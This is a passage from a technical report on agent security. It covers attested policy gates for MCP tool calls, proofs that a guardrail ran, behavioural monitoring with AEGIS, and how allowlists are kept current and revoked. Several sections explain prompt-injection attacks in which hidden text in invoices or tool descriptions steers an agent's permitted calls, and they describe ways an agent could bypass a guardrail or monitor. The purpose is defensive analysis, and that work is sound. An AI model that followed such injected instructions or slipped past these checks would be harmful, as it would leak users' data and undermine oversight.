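| Change the amount of a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

In the last attack, the user asks the agent to transfer 125 dollars, and the hidden instruction adds 1,000. The policy makes the agent ask the user before any transfer, so the 0% result depends on the user noticing the wrong amount. Bodea and colleagues report no test with real users.

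The other four results are good evidence that the gate enforces its rules, but weak evidence about how well a company would choose rules in advance, because Bodea and colleagues already knew each attack when they wrote the policy against it.

Blocking a malicious call also doesn't complete the user's task. The next table gives the share of requests that led to a correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Attack without a policy | Attack with a policy |
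|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policy helped all three models, because a model that receives an error can try something else. But even the best model completed far fewer tasks under attack than without one. Bodea and colleagues didn't report results for the policy without an attack, so the tests don't show how often it interferes with ordinary work.

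Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, so the 12 calls in the invoice run would take about half a second longer. Because the prototype lacked hardware isolation, the tests can't show whether a compromised agent could tamper with the gate.

### What ships in Confidential MCP

Confidential MCP, which launched as a developer preview on 23 June 2026, is a separate gateway that the agent calls instead of calling its tools directly. The agent can run anywhere. The gateway's policies use Cedar, a language for access rules. The gateway can allow each call, refuse it or redact part of it, for instance by removing a supplier's address before the call reaches the tool.

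Before it handles any calls, the gateway measures its own code, the policy files and its configuration, and ties the result to the hardware evidence. The configuration matters because it sets the enforcement mode, and besides the advisory mode there is a silent mode, in which the gateway neither logs nor blocks forbidden calls. Because the gateway takes these measurements itself, a modified gateway could report the hash of the original. The verifier therefore also has to check the hardware's own measurement and make sure it covers the gateway's code.

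The gateway can reload its policy while running, and it produces new evidence each time. The data service therefore has to check again to detect a change, which it doesn't have to do with Parma because the hash is fixed. The company can instead pin one policy hash, in which case the gateway won't start if automatic reloading is on.

The documentation from AgenTrust and the July 2026 article by Siddique put the parts of the project at different stages:

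| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Policy checks, signed records and an offline verifier | Available in the preview |
| Checking evidence from AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX | Validated against real hardware evidence |
| Checking evidence from a TPM | Available, but not validated in the same way |
| Sandbox that confines the agent | Experimental |
| Public log of the signed records | In progress |
| Attestation of the tool's server | Planned |
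| Evidence from confidential GPUs | Planned |

The experimental sandbox is the main weakness for the invoice run. The evidence shows which policy the gateway applies to the calls it receives, but unless the company confines the agent by other means, the agent may be making other calls directly.

By default, the automatic setting on most machines checks for a TPM before SEV-SNP or TDX, although AgenTrust rates the TPM's assurance as medium and that of the other two as high. A company that wants SEV-SNP evidence should select it explicitly. The defaults in version 0.3.0 could also leave a test gateway open to every network the machine was on, with no access token. Version 0.4.0 prevents this.

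Cedar's limits would require some changes to the invoice policy. According to AWS's *Limitations*, Cedar has no regular expressions, only wildcards. A Cedar pattern could require an account number to start with "CH", but it couldn't restrict the remaining characters to letters and digits. Cedar's fractional numbers have at most four decimal places, which is enough for invoice amounts but not for every exchange rate.

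### Proof that a named safety check ran

The policies in Omega and Confidential MCP consist of exact rules. Developers also use guardrails, programs that screen an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls, often using a second model to judge whether text is safe. Users of an online agent normally have to trust the developer's claim that the guardrail runs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check this without making the developer publish the agent.

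The developer places an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. A TEE measures the wrapper as it loads, and the developer loads the private agent only afterwards. For each answer, the TEE signs a statement that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the answer. A user can calculate the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the signed one. Unlike Omega's report, which also covers the agent's code and model, this proof deliberately omits them to keep them secret.

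Jin and colleagues tried the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Guardrail checks and answers took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Signing the statement added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took the user 5 milliseconds. The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the ordinary server's $0.0104. The increase is mainly due to the extra memory the enclave needs, so a company that already rents a large server would probably see a smaller increase.

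The design detected every change that Jin and colleagues made to the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the answer. But they warn developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

Guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in one set of tests. A dishonest developer can also study a public guardrail and practise getting harmful answers past it.

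The wrapper also has to keep the agent from bypassing the guardrail. Because the TEE doesn't measure the agent, an agent that could run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might switch the guardrail off. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers supply only text, such as prompts, and no executable code. That would rule out an invoice agent whose tools run scripts inside the enclave.

The measurement in these tests covered the code that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard itself, which ran behind another company's API. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust that service.

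### Why a measured model can still be steered

Evidence can include hashes of the model's weights and of the company's instructions to it. These hashes don't show which tool the model will pick, because the choice also depends on everything else the model has read. In Omega's tests, GPT OSS 120B, with the same weights throughout, made the correct call for 99% of ordinary requests, but attacks using hidden instructions succeeded 98% of the time when no policy was in place.

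A policy limits which calls the model can make, but the model still chooses among them. If hidden text leads the model to look up another firm's bank account, the gate forwards the request because it uses a permitted tool and a correctly formatted account number. Hidden text can steer the agent to any call the policy permits, and the evidence from 09:00 would look the same whether or not that happened.

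The hidden text could also be in a tool's description. Docker's *MCP policy reference* describes a gate whose Cedar rules don't apply to tool listings, so a listing can include tools that the policy forbids. A model could read malicious instructions in a forbidden tool's description and carry them out with a tool it is allowed to call.

### Narrower rules and what they cost

By writing a policy for each task, a company can limit how far its agent can be steered. The invoice run needs only four of the 40 tools, so its policy can block the other 36. But the company would have to know in advance which four tools the run needs. A policy written for domestic invoices, for example, would have blocked the currency converter, which the run needed for one supplier's Swiss francs.

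A policy can also restrict the arguments of a call. In the transfer attack on Omega, a rule that fixed the amount at 125 dollars would have stopped the transfer without anyone having to notice the change. Omega lets the agent's provider write a policy with blanks that the user fills in for each request. This saves work, but each set of values gives the policy a different hash. The data service then needs a new reference value for every task, or a way to check the filled-in values separately.

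Call limits are simpler to set. The invoice policy permits two account checks, so hidden text can't make the agent look up hundreds of accounts. Hidden text can still make the agent use both checks on the wrong accounts, and the gate then refuses checks on the right ones. The limit would also stop a legitimate run that needed a third check.

User approval can catch misuse that the rules don't cover. In Docker's gate, each confirmation applies to one request, and the gate refuses the call if it cannot ask the user. An overnight invoice run would therefore fail at every call that needs approval. Approvals would interrupt the user twice per run if only the two account checks needed them, or 12 times if every call did, and people who approve many routine requests may stop reading them. The gate can also verify only that the client program sent a confirmation, not that anyone compared the account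 number with the invoice.

### Policies that a model writes

A language model could write the narrow policy for each task so that the company doesn't have to. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on shared computing clusters and includes this option. The model reads the task description and infers a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data the agent needs. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's identifier so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

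The signature protects the profile from changes, but it doesn't ensure that the model's inferences are correct. Li and colleagues say that high-assurance deployments still need a person to review the constraints. They report no separate test of how often the inferred constraints are right, and leave better ways to trace and review them to future work.

The data service has no reference value for a newly written policy. The evidence could instead cover the model that wrote the policy, the model's instructions and the task description. This would show how the policy was produced but not what it permits, because the same model can write a different policy from the same description.

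If the model writes the policy before the agent opens any invoices, hidden text in the invoices can't influence the policy, but the model can't account for the Swiss francs either. If the model revises the policy after reading the invoices, it can add the currency converter, but the hidden text could also cause it to add the email tool.

The company can limit the damage by combining the generated policy with a fixed one that people have reviewed:

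call allowed ⇒ fixed policy permits it ∧ generated policy permits it.

The data service then needs to recognise only the fixed policy and the gate that combines it with the generated policy. A badly generated policy can block useful calls, but it can't permit anything that the fixed policy forbids. However, the fixed policy has to be broad enough for every task, and the data service can't rely on any narrower limits.

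### Judging the agent by what it does

A gate on MCP calls can't monitor what a permitted script does after it starts. AEGIS uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, to record when an agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to the network or starts programs. By default, a monitor on each machine sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the summary with the profile for the authorised job and can then slow the job down, revoke its file access, suspend it or end it.

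Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation, because the evidence describes what the agent did. In the invoice run, AEGIS could detect a script that contacts an unlisted web service, even though the gate checked only the call to the script tool, which was permitted.

On a real machine, AEGIS detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each. How quickly it did so depended on how often the monitor reported:

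| Interval between reports | Median time to detection | Processor time used by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 500 milliseconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

The detection times are half the reporting interval because Li and colleagues started each attack midway between reports. With reports every second, the attacks sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. That is very little of a scientific dataset, but 50 bytes can hold two Swiss bank-account numbers. Omega's gate would stop a forbidden call before any data left, if the call went through the gate.

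Coverage also depends on which checks are active. In a separate controlled test, the constraints caught three of the four attacks. AEGIS caught the fourth only with a list of known injection patterns, which is off by default. A version that checked only file paths caught none of the four.

AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions, a small sample that Li and colleagues put together themselves. Even if the sample were random, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

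Li and colleagues also assume that the operating system kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler can be trusted, which is reasonable for a university that runs its own cluster. The company rents its server from an operator it doesn't trust, so it would have to run the monitor inside the TEE and include both the monitor and the kernel in the measurement. AEGIS could still monitor only the agent's side of a call to a remote tool.

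### Whether the policy was the right one

Siddique's caveat that a record doesn't show the policy was good also applies to AEGIS, because AEGIS doesn't count an action as a violation if the profile fails to restrict it. Even small mistakes in the profile can make this limitation matter.

In Docker's gate, a rule marked `@requireApproval` makes the agent ask the user. If the rule is marked `@requireConsent` instead, the gate ignores the label and permits the call without asking. One of the example policies that Bodea and colleagues print contains a similar mistake. It permits the function `buy_item` but limits the number of calls to `but_item`. If the gate enforced that rule as printed, the count would stay at zero and the agent could buy any number of guitars. The tests blocked every repeated purchase, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version. In both cases, the hardware would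 attest the faulty policy just as it would a correct one.

Attestation still makes a policy easier to examine, because it ties the run to one exact text. The data service's owners can read that text before they accept its hash. They can also test it by running last month's legitimate calls and a set of known attacks through the gate, which always gives the same answers to the same sequence of calls. Without attestation, the operator could run a different policy from the one the owners tested. The owners' tests find only the mistakes that someone thought to look for. Outsiders can't review the policy if they have only its hash.

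Jin and colleagues suggest that users accept only guardrails that the wider community regards as best practice, based on research, shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break them. This would help people who can't judge a guardrail themselves. But publishing a guardrail that relies on a model's judgement also gives attackers a copy to practise on. Publishing exact rules is less risky, because reading a rule doesn't help anyone break it. An attacker who read the invoice policy would learn that a third account check will fail, but also that each of the first two can send 34 characters of the attacker's choice to the bank-account checker.

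## Allowlists of acceptable measurements and how they grow

A gate that permits the bank-account checker by name can still pass the call to a program that nobody at the company has reviewed. To prevent this, the gate or a verifier must check a measurement of the program against an allowlist. The usual ways of producing the values on that list give different assurances.

### Where the values come from

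If the company has a tool's source code, it can use a reproducible build, which produces the same bytes from the same source whoever runs it. Many ordinary builds don't, because compilers write details such as the build time into the program. With a reproducible build, one engineer reads the source, builds the tool and records its hash. A second engineer repeats the build on another machine, and if the hashes match, the company knows which source the allowlist entry corresponds to.

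An attested build is an alternative when builds aren't reproducible. *Kettle* (2026) describes a build system that attests how it made a program. The verifier then has to recognise Kettle itself, whose measurement also covers the firmware, kernel and virtual machine image beneath it. This requires an allowlist with an acceptable measurement for each signed Kettle release, but that list could be much shorter than a list of individual tools if many tools share one build system.

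A publisher can also supply the hash of each release, and is the only practical source for it when the code is secret. A match shows that the company has the program the publisher released, but not that anyone outside the publisher has examined it.

The quickest way to build an allowlist is to run the software on a clean machine and record whatever it loads. *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, from the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, advises users to do this on an isolated computer, because any malicious file already present would end up on the list. A recorded run can also miss legitimate files. If the invoice agent handles only domestic invoices during the recording, it never starts the currency converter, so the converter's libraries will be missing from the list when a bill in Swiss francs arrives.

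### Matching evidence with CoRIM

One verifier can read values from all publishers only if they use a common format. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, called CoRIM. The version of 1 November 2026 isn't a standard yet. It is in last call, a final round of comments before its IETF working group passes it on.

A CoRIM file contains descriptions of hardware, firmware or software, and it can state who produced them and how long they are valid. Each reference record names one component and gives its expected measurements. For the bank-account checker, matching would work roughly like this:

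1. The verifier checks who signed the file and whether it accepts that signer's word about this tool.
2. It checks the evidence and enters the reported measurement in a working record, marked as the attester's claim.
3. It looks for reference records that name the bank-account checker.
4. It compares the measurements. If one matches, it adds the publisher's backing to the claim.
5. The company's own policy decides what to do with a claim that has no such backing.

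The verifier has to look up the name before it compares hashes. If it checked only whether a hash was somewhere on the list, the email tool could answer calls meant for the bank-account checker, because the company accepts both programs.

A gate can do a simpler version of this lookup. The 120 SHA-256 values for the invoice agent's tools take 3,840 bytes, so the gate can keep them in memory. As with any delegated verifier, the gate's own measurement then has to cover the list or the key that signs it.

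The list can also stay with its publishers until a verifier requests it. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* page includes CoSERV, a draft query format for fetching reference values from different providers. An auditor may need to know which version of the list was in force on a given day. Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes recording each version in Rekor, a log designed to reveal tampering.

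### 120 entries or 4^40 hashes

If the company lists each accepted tool version separately, it needs

40 × 3 = 120 entries.

Suppose the evidence instead contains a single hash over the agent's whole tool set. Each tool can be absent or present in one of three versions, which makes four possibilities per tool. A change to any tool changes the hash, so the possibilities multiply:

4^40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 values.

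A computer that calculated a billion of these hashes every second would need about 38 million years to finish the list. The gap opens quickly as the catalogue grows:

| Tools in the catalogue | Separate entries | Possible values of a single hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 120 | about 1.2 × 10^24 |

Limiting the size of a run doesn't solve the problem. If every run had to use exactly four tools, each in one version, there would still be 91,390 ways to choose the tools and 81 ways to choose their versions, which gives about 7.4 million values.

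A single hash is practical when the attester sends the list of components with it, as Linux does with its measurement log and TPM register. The verifier can then look up each component among the 120 entries.

The number of acceptable values multiplies in the same way when a single start-up measurement covers a whole virtual machine. If the company accepts two firmware versions, three kernels and five releases of the agent program, the combined measurement has 30 acceptable values, whereas measuring each component separately requires only 10 allowlist entries.

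### Combinations that need a rule

Giving each tool version its own entry keeps the allowlist short, because no entry has to specify the versions of the other tools. A verifier that uses such a list will therefore accept any combination of listed versions, including one that nobody has tried.

Suppose version 2 of the currency converter writes 12.50 as "12,50". Version 1 of the purchase-order lookup ignores commas, so it reads the amount as 1,250. Both versions passed review, and both work correctly with other tools. Removing either from the list would also block the combinations that work, so the company needs a rule:

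run allowed ⇒ every tool version is on the list ∧ not (converter is version 2 ∧ lookup is version 1).

This one line rules out a sixteenth of the 4^40 possible tool sets. The gate has to record which versions the agent has already used, because the calls arrive one at a time. A stateless policy, such as those Kulke described for Confidential Containers, would approve each call without detecting the conflict.

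Someone also has to discover the conflict. Forty tools with three versions each form 780 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, so testing every combination would take 7,020 tests, compared with 120 for testing each version alone. Some conflicts involve security rather than formatting. A tool that reads supplier records and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, but an agent that has both could follow hidden instructions to email the records out.

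*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes PALÆMON, a system that gives secrets to attested programs according to a policy. A policy can restrict which program measurements may be combined with which sets of files. For example, an application that uses a Python interpreter can accept only the pairs of interpreter and libraries that an outside service has checked. This adds administrative work, because a policy board has to approve a policy update before a new version can start.

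CoRIM leaves this work to additional records. In the draft's example, a group has one acceptable measurement for one object and two for another, and the verifier accepts both combinations. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a reference record alone generally can't describe a complex device, because it covers only one component. Whoever writes the manifest can include a conditional endorsement, a statement that the verifier adds when several measurements match at once. The company could use one to label the faulty pair of tools incompatible, and then refuse any run with that label.

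The refusal would still be written in the verifier's own policy language. The working group's charter covers formats for reference values and endorsements but excludes formats for the policies that verifiers apply to them. Two companies could therefore exchange their 120 entries in CoRIM but would have no common IETF format for their rules.

### What Linux users have found

Linux administrators have dealt with long allowlists for years. According to *PDRIMA* (2025), the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) dates from 2004. A later extension lets the machine itself compare files with precomputed values. Keylime sends IMA's log and a signed quote from the TPM at regular intervals to a remote verifier, which compares the log with an allowlist.

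Schear, Cable and colleagues, who introduced Keylime, attributed the limited use of trusted computing partly to its complexity. Keylime made the protocol easier to deploy, but users still have to supply the allowlist. Keylime's policy tool can compile one from a machine's files, a repository of software packages or an existing IMA log. An older edition of Keylime's documentation, *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, warns that a file missing from the allowlist puts the machine in a failed state, and leaves users to devise their own way of maintaining it.

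*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports a test in which a server ran a script that wasn't on its allowlist. Keylime detected the mismatch in under a second, and after about three seconds the other servers had cut off their encrypted connections to the machine. That speed is useful against an intruder, but a legitimate update that someone forgot to list would cause the same mismatch, and the company would lose a working server just as quickly.

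Updates are the usual cause of such false alarms. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) identifies them as a major obstacle to using these technologies in production, because security patches arrive often and may install automatically. The problem remained in 2025. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), a 2025 case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues found that operating system updates caused false alarms, that the checks also missed some attacks, and that automatically generated policies were a way to reduce the problem. Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters, in *Toward usable open source remote attestation for cloud and edge* (2025), also named policy generation and update handling among the remaining gaps.

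*SLEUTH* (2018), which reconstructs attacks from an operating system's records of program activity, gives an idea of how quickly an allowlist could grow. Its developers tested it on four Ubuntu servers for three to five days each. The servers received four security updates and one upgrade that changed 110 packages, and these updates and the upgrade downloaded more than 10,000 files in total. IMA might not measure all of those files, but an administrator with a list of exact hashes might have had to add thousands of entries within a week.

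Administrators can shorten a list by excluding files that change often. Keylime accepts patterns such as `/tmp/.*`, which covers everything in the folder for temporary files, and openSUSE uses files' security labels to find changing parts of the system such as logs. The exclusions reduce false alarms, but Keylime never fails a machine over an excluded file, so an attacker who can run a program from `/tmp` may go unnoticed.

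The invoice agent's list looks manageable beside these numbers, but it stays at 120 entries only if each tool version has a single hash. If the company also measured 50 library files separately for each version, and no two versions shared a file, the list would grow to more than 6,000 entries. Automation can keep such a list up to date, but a program that copies new hashes from a publisher's repository doesn't review anything, so the company would in effect be trusting the publisher.

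### Accepting anything from a named publisher

The company can make that trust explicit by listing publishers' signing keys instead of hashes. If eight publishers made the 40 tools, the gate would need eight keys, and new versions would work without any change to the list. The gate should still tie each key to particular tools, so that the currency converter's publisher can't sign a replacement for the bank-account checker.

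*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* applies this to Linux. A trusted organisation repackages each update and adds signatures for the files inside. The machine's monitoring system can then verify that a changed file came from an approved update, so the change no longer raises a false alarm. In *SLEUTH*, one rule trusting Ubuntu's verified package installers was enough to mark all of the 10,000 or more downloaded files as harmless.

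That rule would also have accepted a malicious file if it had arrived in a properly signed package. A rule that trusted the publisher's signature would have let through the postmark-mcp update that leaked messages, while a list of reviewed hashes would have blocked the update until someone reviewed it. A rule that trusts signatures would also accept a malicious update signed with a stolen key.

A signature also remains valid on old software. An attacker who controls the download server can offer an old release with a known flaw, or hide the latest release so that the machine never gets the fix. CoRIM lets an endorser set a minimum security version, which excludes any release below it without listing each release that is still allowed.

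### Accepting a certified property

In 2004, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed property-based attestation. They objected that exact measurements reveal a machine's whole configuration, and that a service could use them to shut out competitors' software. In their approach, a trusted third party examines configurations and certifies that they have some property. The machine then proves that its configuration has the property, and may not have to reveal the configuration itself.

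For the invoice run, the data service could replace 120 hashes with a single requirement that tools never store account numbers, and a list of certifiers it trusts. If the bank-account checker's developers released version 4, the data service would not have to change anything once one of them had approved the new version.

The certifier still has to examine each version and maintain the long list, but many companies can share one certifier instead of repeating the same reviews. The data service no longer knows exactly which code ran, and it depends on the certifier's tests and on a precise definition of the property. For example, it may be unclear whether "never stores account numbers" rules out a log file that the tool deletes after an hour.

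CoRIM's endorsements support a similar arrangement. An endorser can attach test or certification results to a component, and the verifier adds them when the component's measurements match. This simplifies the data service's decision, but the verifier still receives the exact measurements, unlike in Sadeghi and Stüble's proposal.

### Attesting what a program does

Vivek Haldar, Deepak Chandra and Michael Franz proposed semantic remote attestation in the same year. It uses a language runtime, such as the one that executes Java programs, to inspect a program's code and monitor it as it runs. The verifier checks the runtime's hash and then relies on the runtime to report the program's behaviour. Two versions of a program with different hashes can both pass if they behave acceptably.

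The data service could ask such a runtime to confirm that the currency converter contacts only one exchange-rate service. Its allowlist would then need an entry for the runtime but not for the converter. However, the runtime can't confirm that the exchange rates are correct, because the program behaves the same whether a rate is right or wrong. The method also requires the tool to run inside a runtime that can attest, and most remote tools don't.

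*LKIM* (Pendergrass and McGill, 2013) describes a related method for the Linux kernel. A program checks important data structures in the running kernel against a detailed model of how they should look. This can expose tampering after loading, which a hash of the kernel file would miss. But someone has to write the model accurately, because errors in it can cause false alarms or missed attacks.

Researchers still use the idea. *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a system that filters messages before releasing them. The relying party specifies the information it needs, and an appraiser then judges both the application's behaviour and the infrastructure that reported it. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, which describes this research, recommends restricting a system's interactions so that the property in question depends on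 only a few measurable parts.

If every call an agent makes has to pass through a gate, the claim "this agent can't send email" depends on the gate, its policy and the network settings, all of which the company can measure. Li and colleagues' AEGIS monitor also compares an agent's actions with declared limits, so it doesn't need a hash for each tool. Neither the gate nor AEGIS would detect a new version of a permitted tool that gave false answers while staying within the limits.

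The table compares what the data service would have to accept for the invoice run:

| Method | What the list contains | Who must be trusted | What the data service gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes | 120 tool versions | Whoever reviewed each version | Immediate use of new versions |
| Named publishers | Eight signing keys | Each publisher, for every future release | Review before a new version runs |
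| Certified properties | Required properties and approved certifiers | The certifiers and their tests | Knowledge of the exact code |
| Observed behaviour | The runtime or monitor, and its limits | The developers of the runtime or monitor | Assurance about anything it can't observe |

Every method in the table also relies on the hardware that signs the evidence. The methods can be combined, for example by accepting signed updates to the currency converter but only reviewed hashes for the bank-account checker.

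### Catalogues that nobody has reviewed

All of these lists depend on someone having judged the tools, their publishers or their limits. The company did this for its 40 tools, but an agent that searches a public registry can find tools no one at the company has heard of. Kraishan's study of MCP's public registry covered 72,606 version records. At an hour per version, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need about three weeks to review the company's own 120 versions and about 40 years to review those in the study.

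A registry entry doesn't establish that a tool is acceptable. The registry stores no tool definitions, so a company that wants to pin one must connect to the server and record what it receives. The company can use that record to detect later changes, but the tool could have been malicious from the start. Trusting signatures doesn't help much either, because signatures from an unknown publisher show only that the same key signed each release.

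Automated scanning, such as Kraishan's, can cover far more tools than people can. A company could use a scan to reject obviously bad tools, but scans can miss disguised instructions, so passing a scan is weak grounds for adding a tool to the allowlist.

If the company keeps a strict allowlist, the agent can search the registry but can't use anything new until someone has reviewed it, so an overnight run might have to wait until morning. The company could instead let the agent call unreviewed tools but send them very little data. A currency converter needs only an amount and two currency codes, so a malicious one could return a wrong rate but couldn't leak a supplier's bank details. The gate can enforce this limit by checking the arguments, and the agent can compare the rate with a second source. This doesn't work for the bank-account checker, which needs the account number.

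## Keeping allowlists current and withdrawing old versions

An allowlist records what the company considered acceptable when someone last edited it. As tools change, an outdated list can block a new version that works well or keep allowing an old version that the company now knows is unsafe. People usually notice a blocked version quickly because the run fails, but a run that uses an unsafe version can look normal.

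### How long an unsafe version stays usable

Take the Friday on which the company learns that version 3 of the bank-account checker has been reporting false matches. Suppose it learns this at 08:00, and its security team needs an hour to confirm the fault and publish a new list. The gate downloads the list once a day and stores the result of each check for an hour. In the worst case, events go like this:

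- At 08:59 on Friday, the gate downloads the old list.
- At 09:00, the company publishes a list without version 3.
- At 08:58 on Saturday, the gate checks version 3 against the old list, accepts it and stores the result.
- At 08:59, the gate downloads the new list.
- At 09:58, the stored result expires, and the gate finally refuses version 3.

In general:

worst-case exposure = time to publish the withdrawal + refresh interval of the list + lifetime of cached results.

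Here that is 25 hours plus the hour of publishing time. An agent that checks invoices every night would use the faulty version at least once more. The refresh interval accounts for most of the delay:

| Refresh interval | Lifetime of cached results | Worst case, plus publishing time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 25 hours |
| 24 hours | 5 minutes | 24 hours 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |
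| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes |

If the gate deletes its stored results whenever a new list arrives, caching adds no delay. But if the gate downloads from a company server that fetches a publisher's list once a day, that extra copy adds another 24 hours to the worst-case delay.

The formula counts time from when the company learns of the fault. By then, version 3 had been giving false matches for four days, since Monday, and a faster allowlist refresh wouldn't have shortened that period.

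### How often a list refuses a good version

The chance of a wrongful refusal depends on how often tools change. If n tools each change at random r times a day on average, the chance that at least one changes within d days is

1 − e^(−n × r × d).

If each of the four tools in the invoice run changes once a month on average, the chance that at least one changes on a given day is 1 − e^(−4/30.4), or about 12%. For the whole catalogue of 40 tools, the chance is about 73%, so whoever maintains the list would have something to review on most days.

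The rate of one change per tool per month is only an assumption. Kraishan counted 37,160 version updates among the 8,900 servers in the MCP registry with more than one version, which is about 4.2 per server over eleven months, or 0.38 a month. At that rate, the chance that at least one of four tools changes in a day falls to about 5%.

The true figure for a particular set of tools could be well above or below this. The calculation understates the rate for the many servers that joined the registry partway through the period, and it misses unpublished changes to remote tools. However, it also leaves out the 59% of all servers that had published only one version and includes one server that published 1,159, both of which raise the average.

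Changes also tend to cluster. Among the servers that changed what they advertised, the median gap between changed versions was one day, and at least half made their first change on the day they appeared. A tool that has just changed may therefore change again soon. The company could avoid some reviews by waiting until a new tool changes less often, but it shouldn't wait if an update fixes a security flaw.

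Remote tools can also disappear. *MCPEvol-Bench* reports that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% between the first and twelfth weeks observed. If none of the failed servers came back, about 28% of the working ones were lost in eleven weeks. An agent that depends on four such servers would then have about a 1.7% chance each day of losing at least one. Updating the allowlist can't restore a lost server, so the company would need a substitute tool.

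A refusal lasts until someone has reviewed the new version and the gate has downloaded the updated list. If these steps take three days, the list blocks at least one of the four tools about 33% of the time with monthly changes, or 14% at the average rate from the registry. This mainly affects remote tools. The company can keep running the old version of a local tool until the review is finished, but it can't stop another firm from replacing a remote one.

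Refreshing the allowlist more often reduces both refusals of good new versions and acceptance of withdrawn ones. Shortening the review of new versions also reduces refusals, but makes it more likely that a bad version gets onto the list.

Model servers have the same problem. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, after a change to the kernel, drivers or inference server of a confidential virtual machine, someone must record and approve the new measurements before production keys become available again. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve rollback values when they update the guest image, so they can return to the previous version if the update fails. But if the update fixed a security flaw, an attacker can use the same values to restore the vulnerable version.

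### Version floors

A minimum security version, which CoRIM supports, is a floor on a number that the publisher raises when it fixes a security flaw:

release accepted ⇒ signature valid ∧ security version number ≥ floor.

Suppose versions 1 and 2 of the currency converter have security version number 1, and version 3, which fixes a flaw in both, has number 2. The company can block both old versions at once by raising the floor to 2. This also blocks any older release that nobody remembered to remove, so a floor is useful when the company accepts everything from a named publisher.

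A floor doesn't help when the newest version is the bad one. The company wants to block version 3 of the bank-account checker and go back to version 2, but any floor that excludes version 3 also excludes version 2. The company has to block version 3 by its hash until the publisher releases a fix.

Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* includes a policy that releases a key only to a program with a specific signer, a specific measurement and a security version number greater than 1. The measurement already limits this policy to one program, so the minimum version number would be more useful in a policy that checked only the signer.

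If the update service is unreachable, the gate can keep using the last floor it received. The agent keeps working, and versions below that floor stay blocked. But the gate doesn't receive notice of new withdrawals, so it may accept newly withdrawn versions until the service is reachable again.

### Lists that expire

An attacker who controls the network can cause such an outage deliberately. The host has this power in Parma's threat model, and the invoice agent also runs on a rented server. The host could let the agent reach its tools but block every download of a new allowlist. The refresh interval in the exposure formula then no longer limits exposure, because the formula holds only if downloads succeed.

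The company can limit this by signing each list with an expiry time and having the gate refuse expired lists. Suppose each list is valid for 24 hours, the company issues new ones continuously, and the gate downloads one every 6 hours. In normal operation, the worst case is 7 hours, which is 6 hours between downloads plus 1 hour for cached results. If an attacker blocks downloads, the worst case is 25 hours, which is the list's 24-hour validity plus the same 1 hour. Both figures exclude publishing time.

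If the update service is unreachable for too long, the list expires and the gate has to block every tool. With these settings, the gate can keep working for at least 18 hours of an outage, because its list is never more than 6 hours old when the outage begins. A shorter validity period reduces exposure to an attacker but gives engineers less time to repair an accidental failure.

The gate must also reject an older list that hasn't expired, or an attacker could undo a withdrawal by supplying yesterday's copy. *RPKI Manifest Number Handling* (Harrison et al., 2025) describes a precedent in internet routing, where the publisher of a signed list of files must increase a number with every new issue and the parties that rely on the list must check it. A gate could make the same check by remembering the highest number it has accepted, but it must store that number where the host can't roll it back.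 The gate also needs a clock that the host can't set back, or the host could make an expired list look current.

The IETF's *CoRIM* (2026) defines a format in which tag lists identify the currently active sources of reference values and endorsements. A publisher could therefore withdraw a set of values by issuing a new tag list that omits it.

### Revocation lists

A revocation list names versions or signing keys that the gate must refuse even if another rule accepts them:

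call allowed ⇒ version accepted ∧ version not revoked ∧ signing key not revoked.

If the allowlist contains exact hashes, the company can delete the bad entry. Revocation matters more when the gate accepts everything a publisher signs, because there is no individual entry to delete. The company can then revoke just the bad release, or revoke the publisher's key, which blocks all the publisher's releases, good and bad. Revoking the key may be the only safe choice after someone steals it.

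A revocation list is often much shorter than an allowlist, so the gate can download it more often. If the gate downloaded it every five minutes, the one-hour cache would become the main delay. The gate should therefore check cached results against the revocation list before each use, which cuts the worst-case delay to about five minutes plus publishing time.

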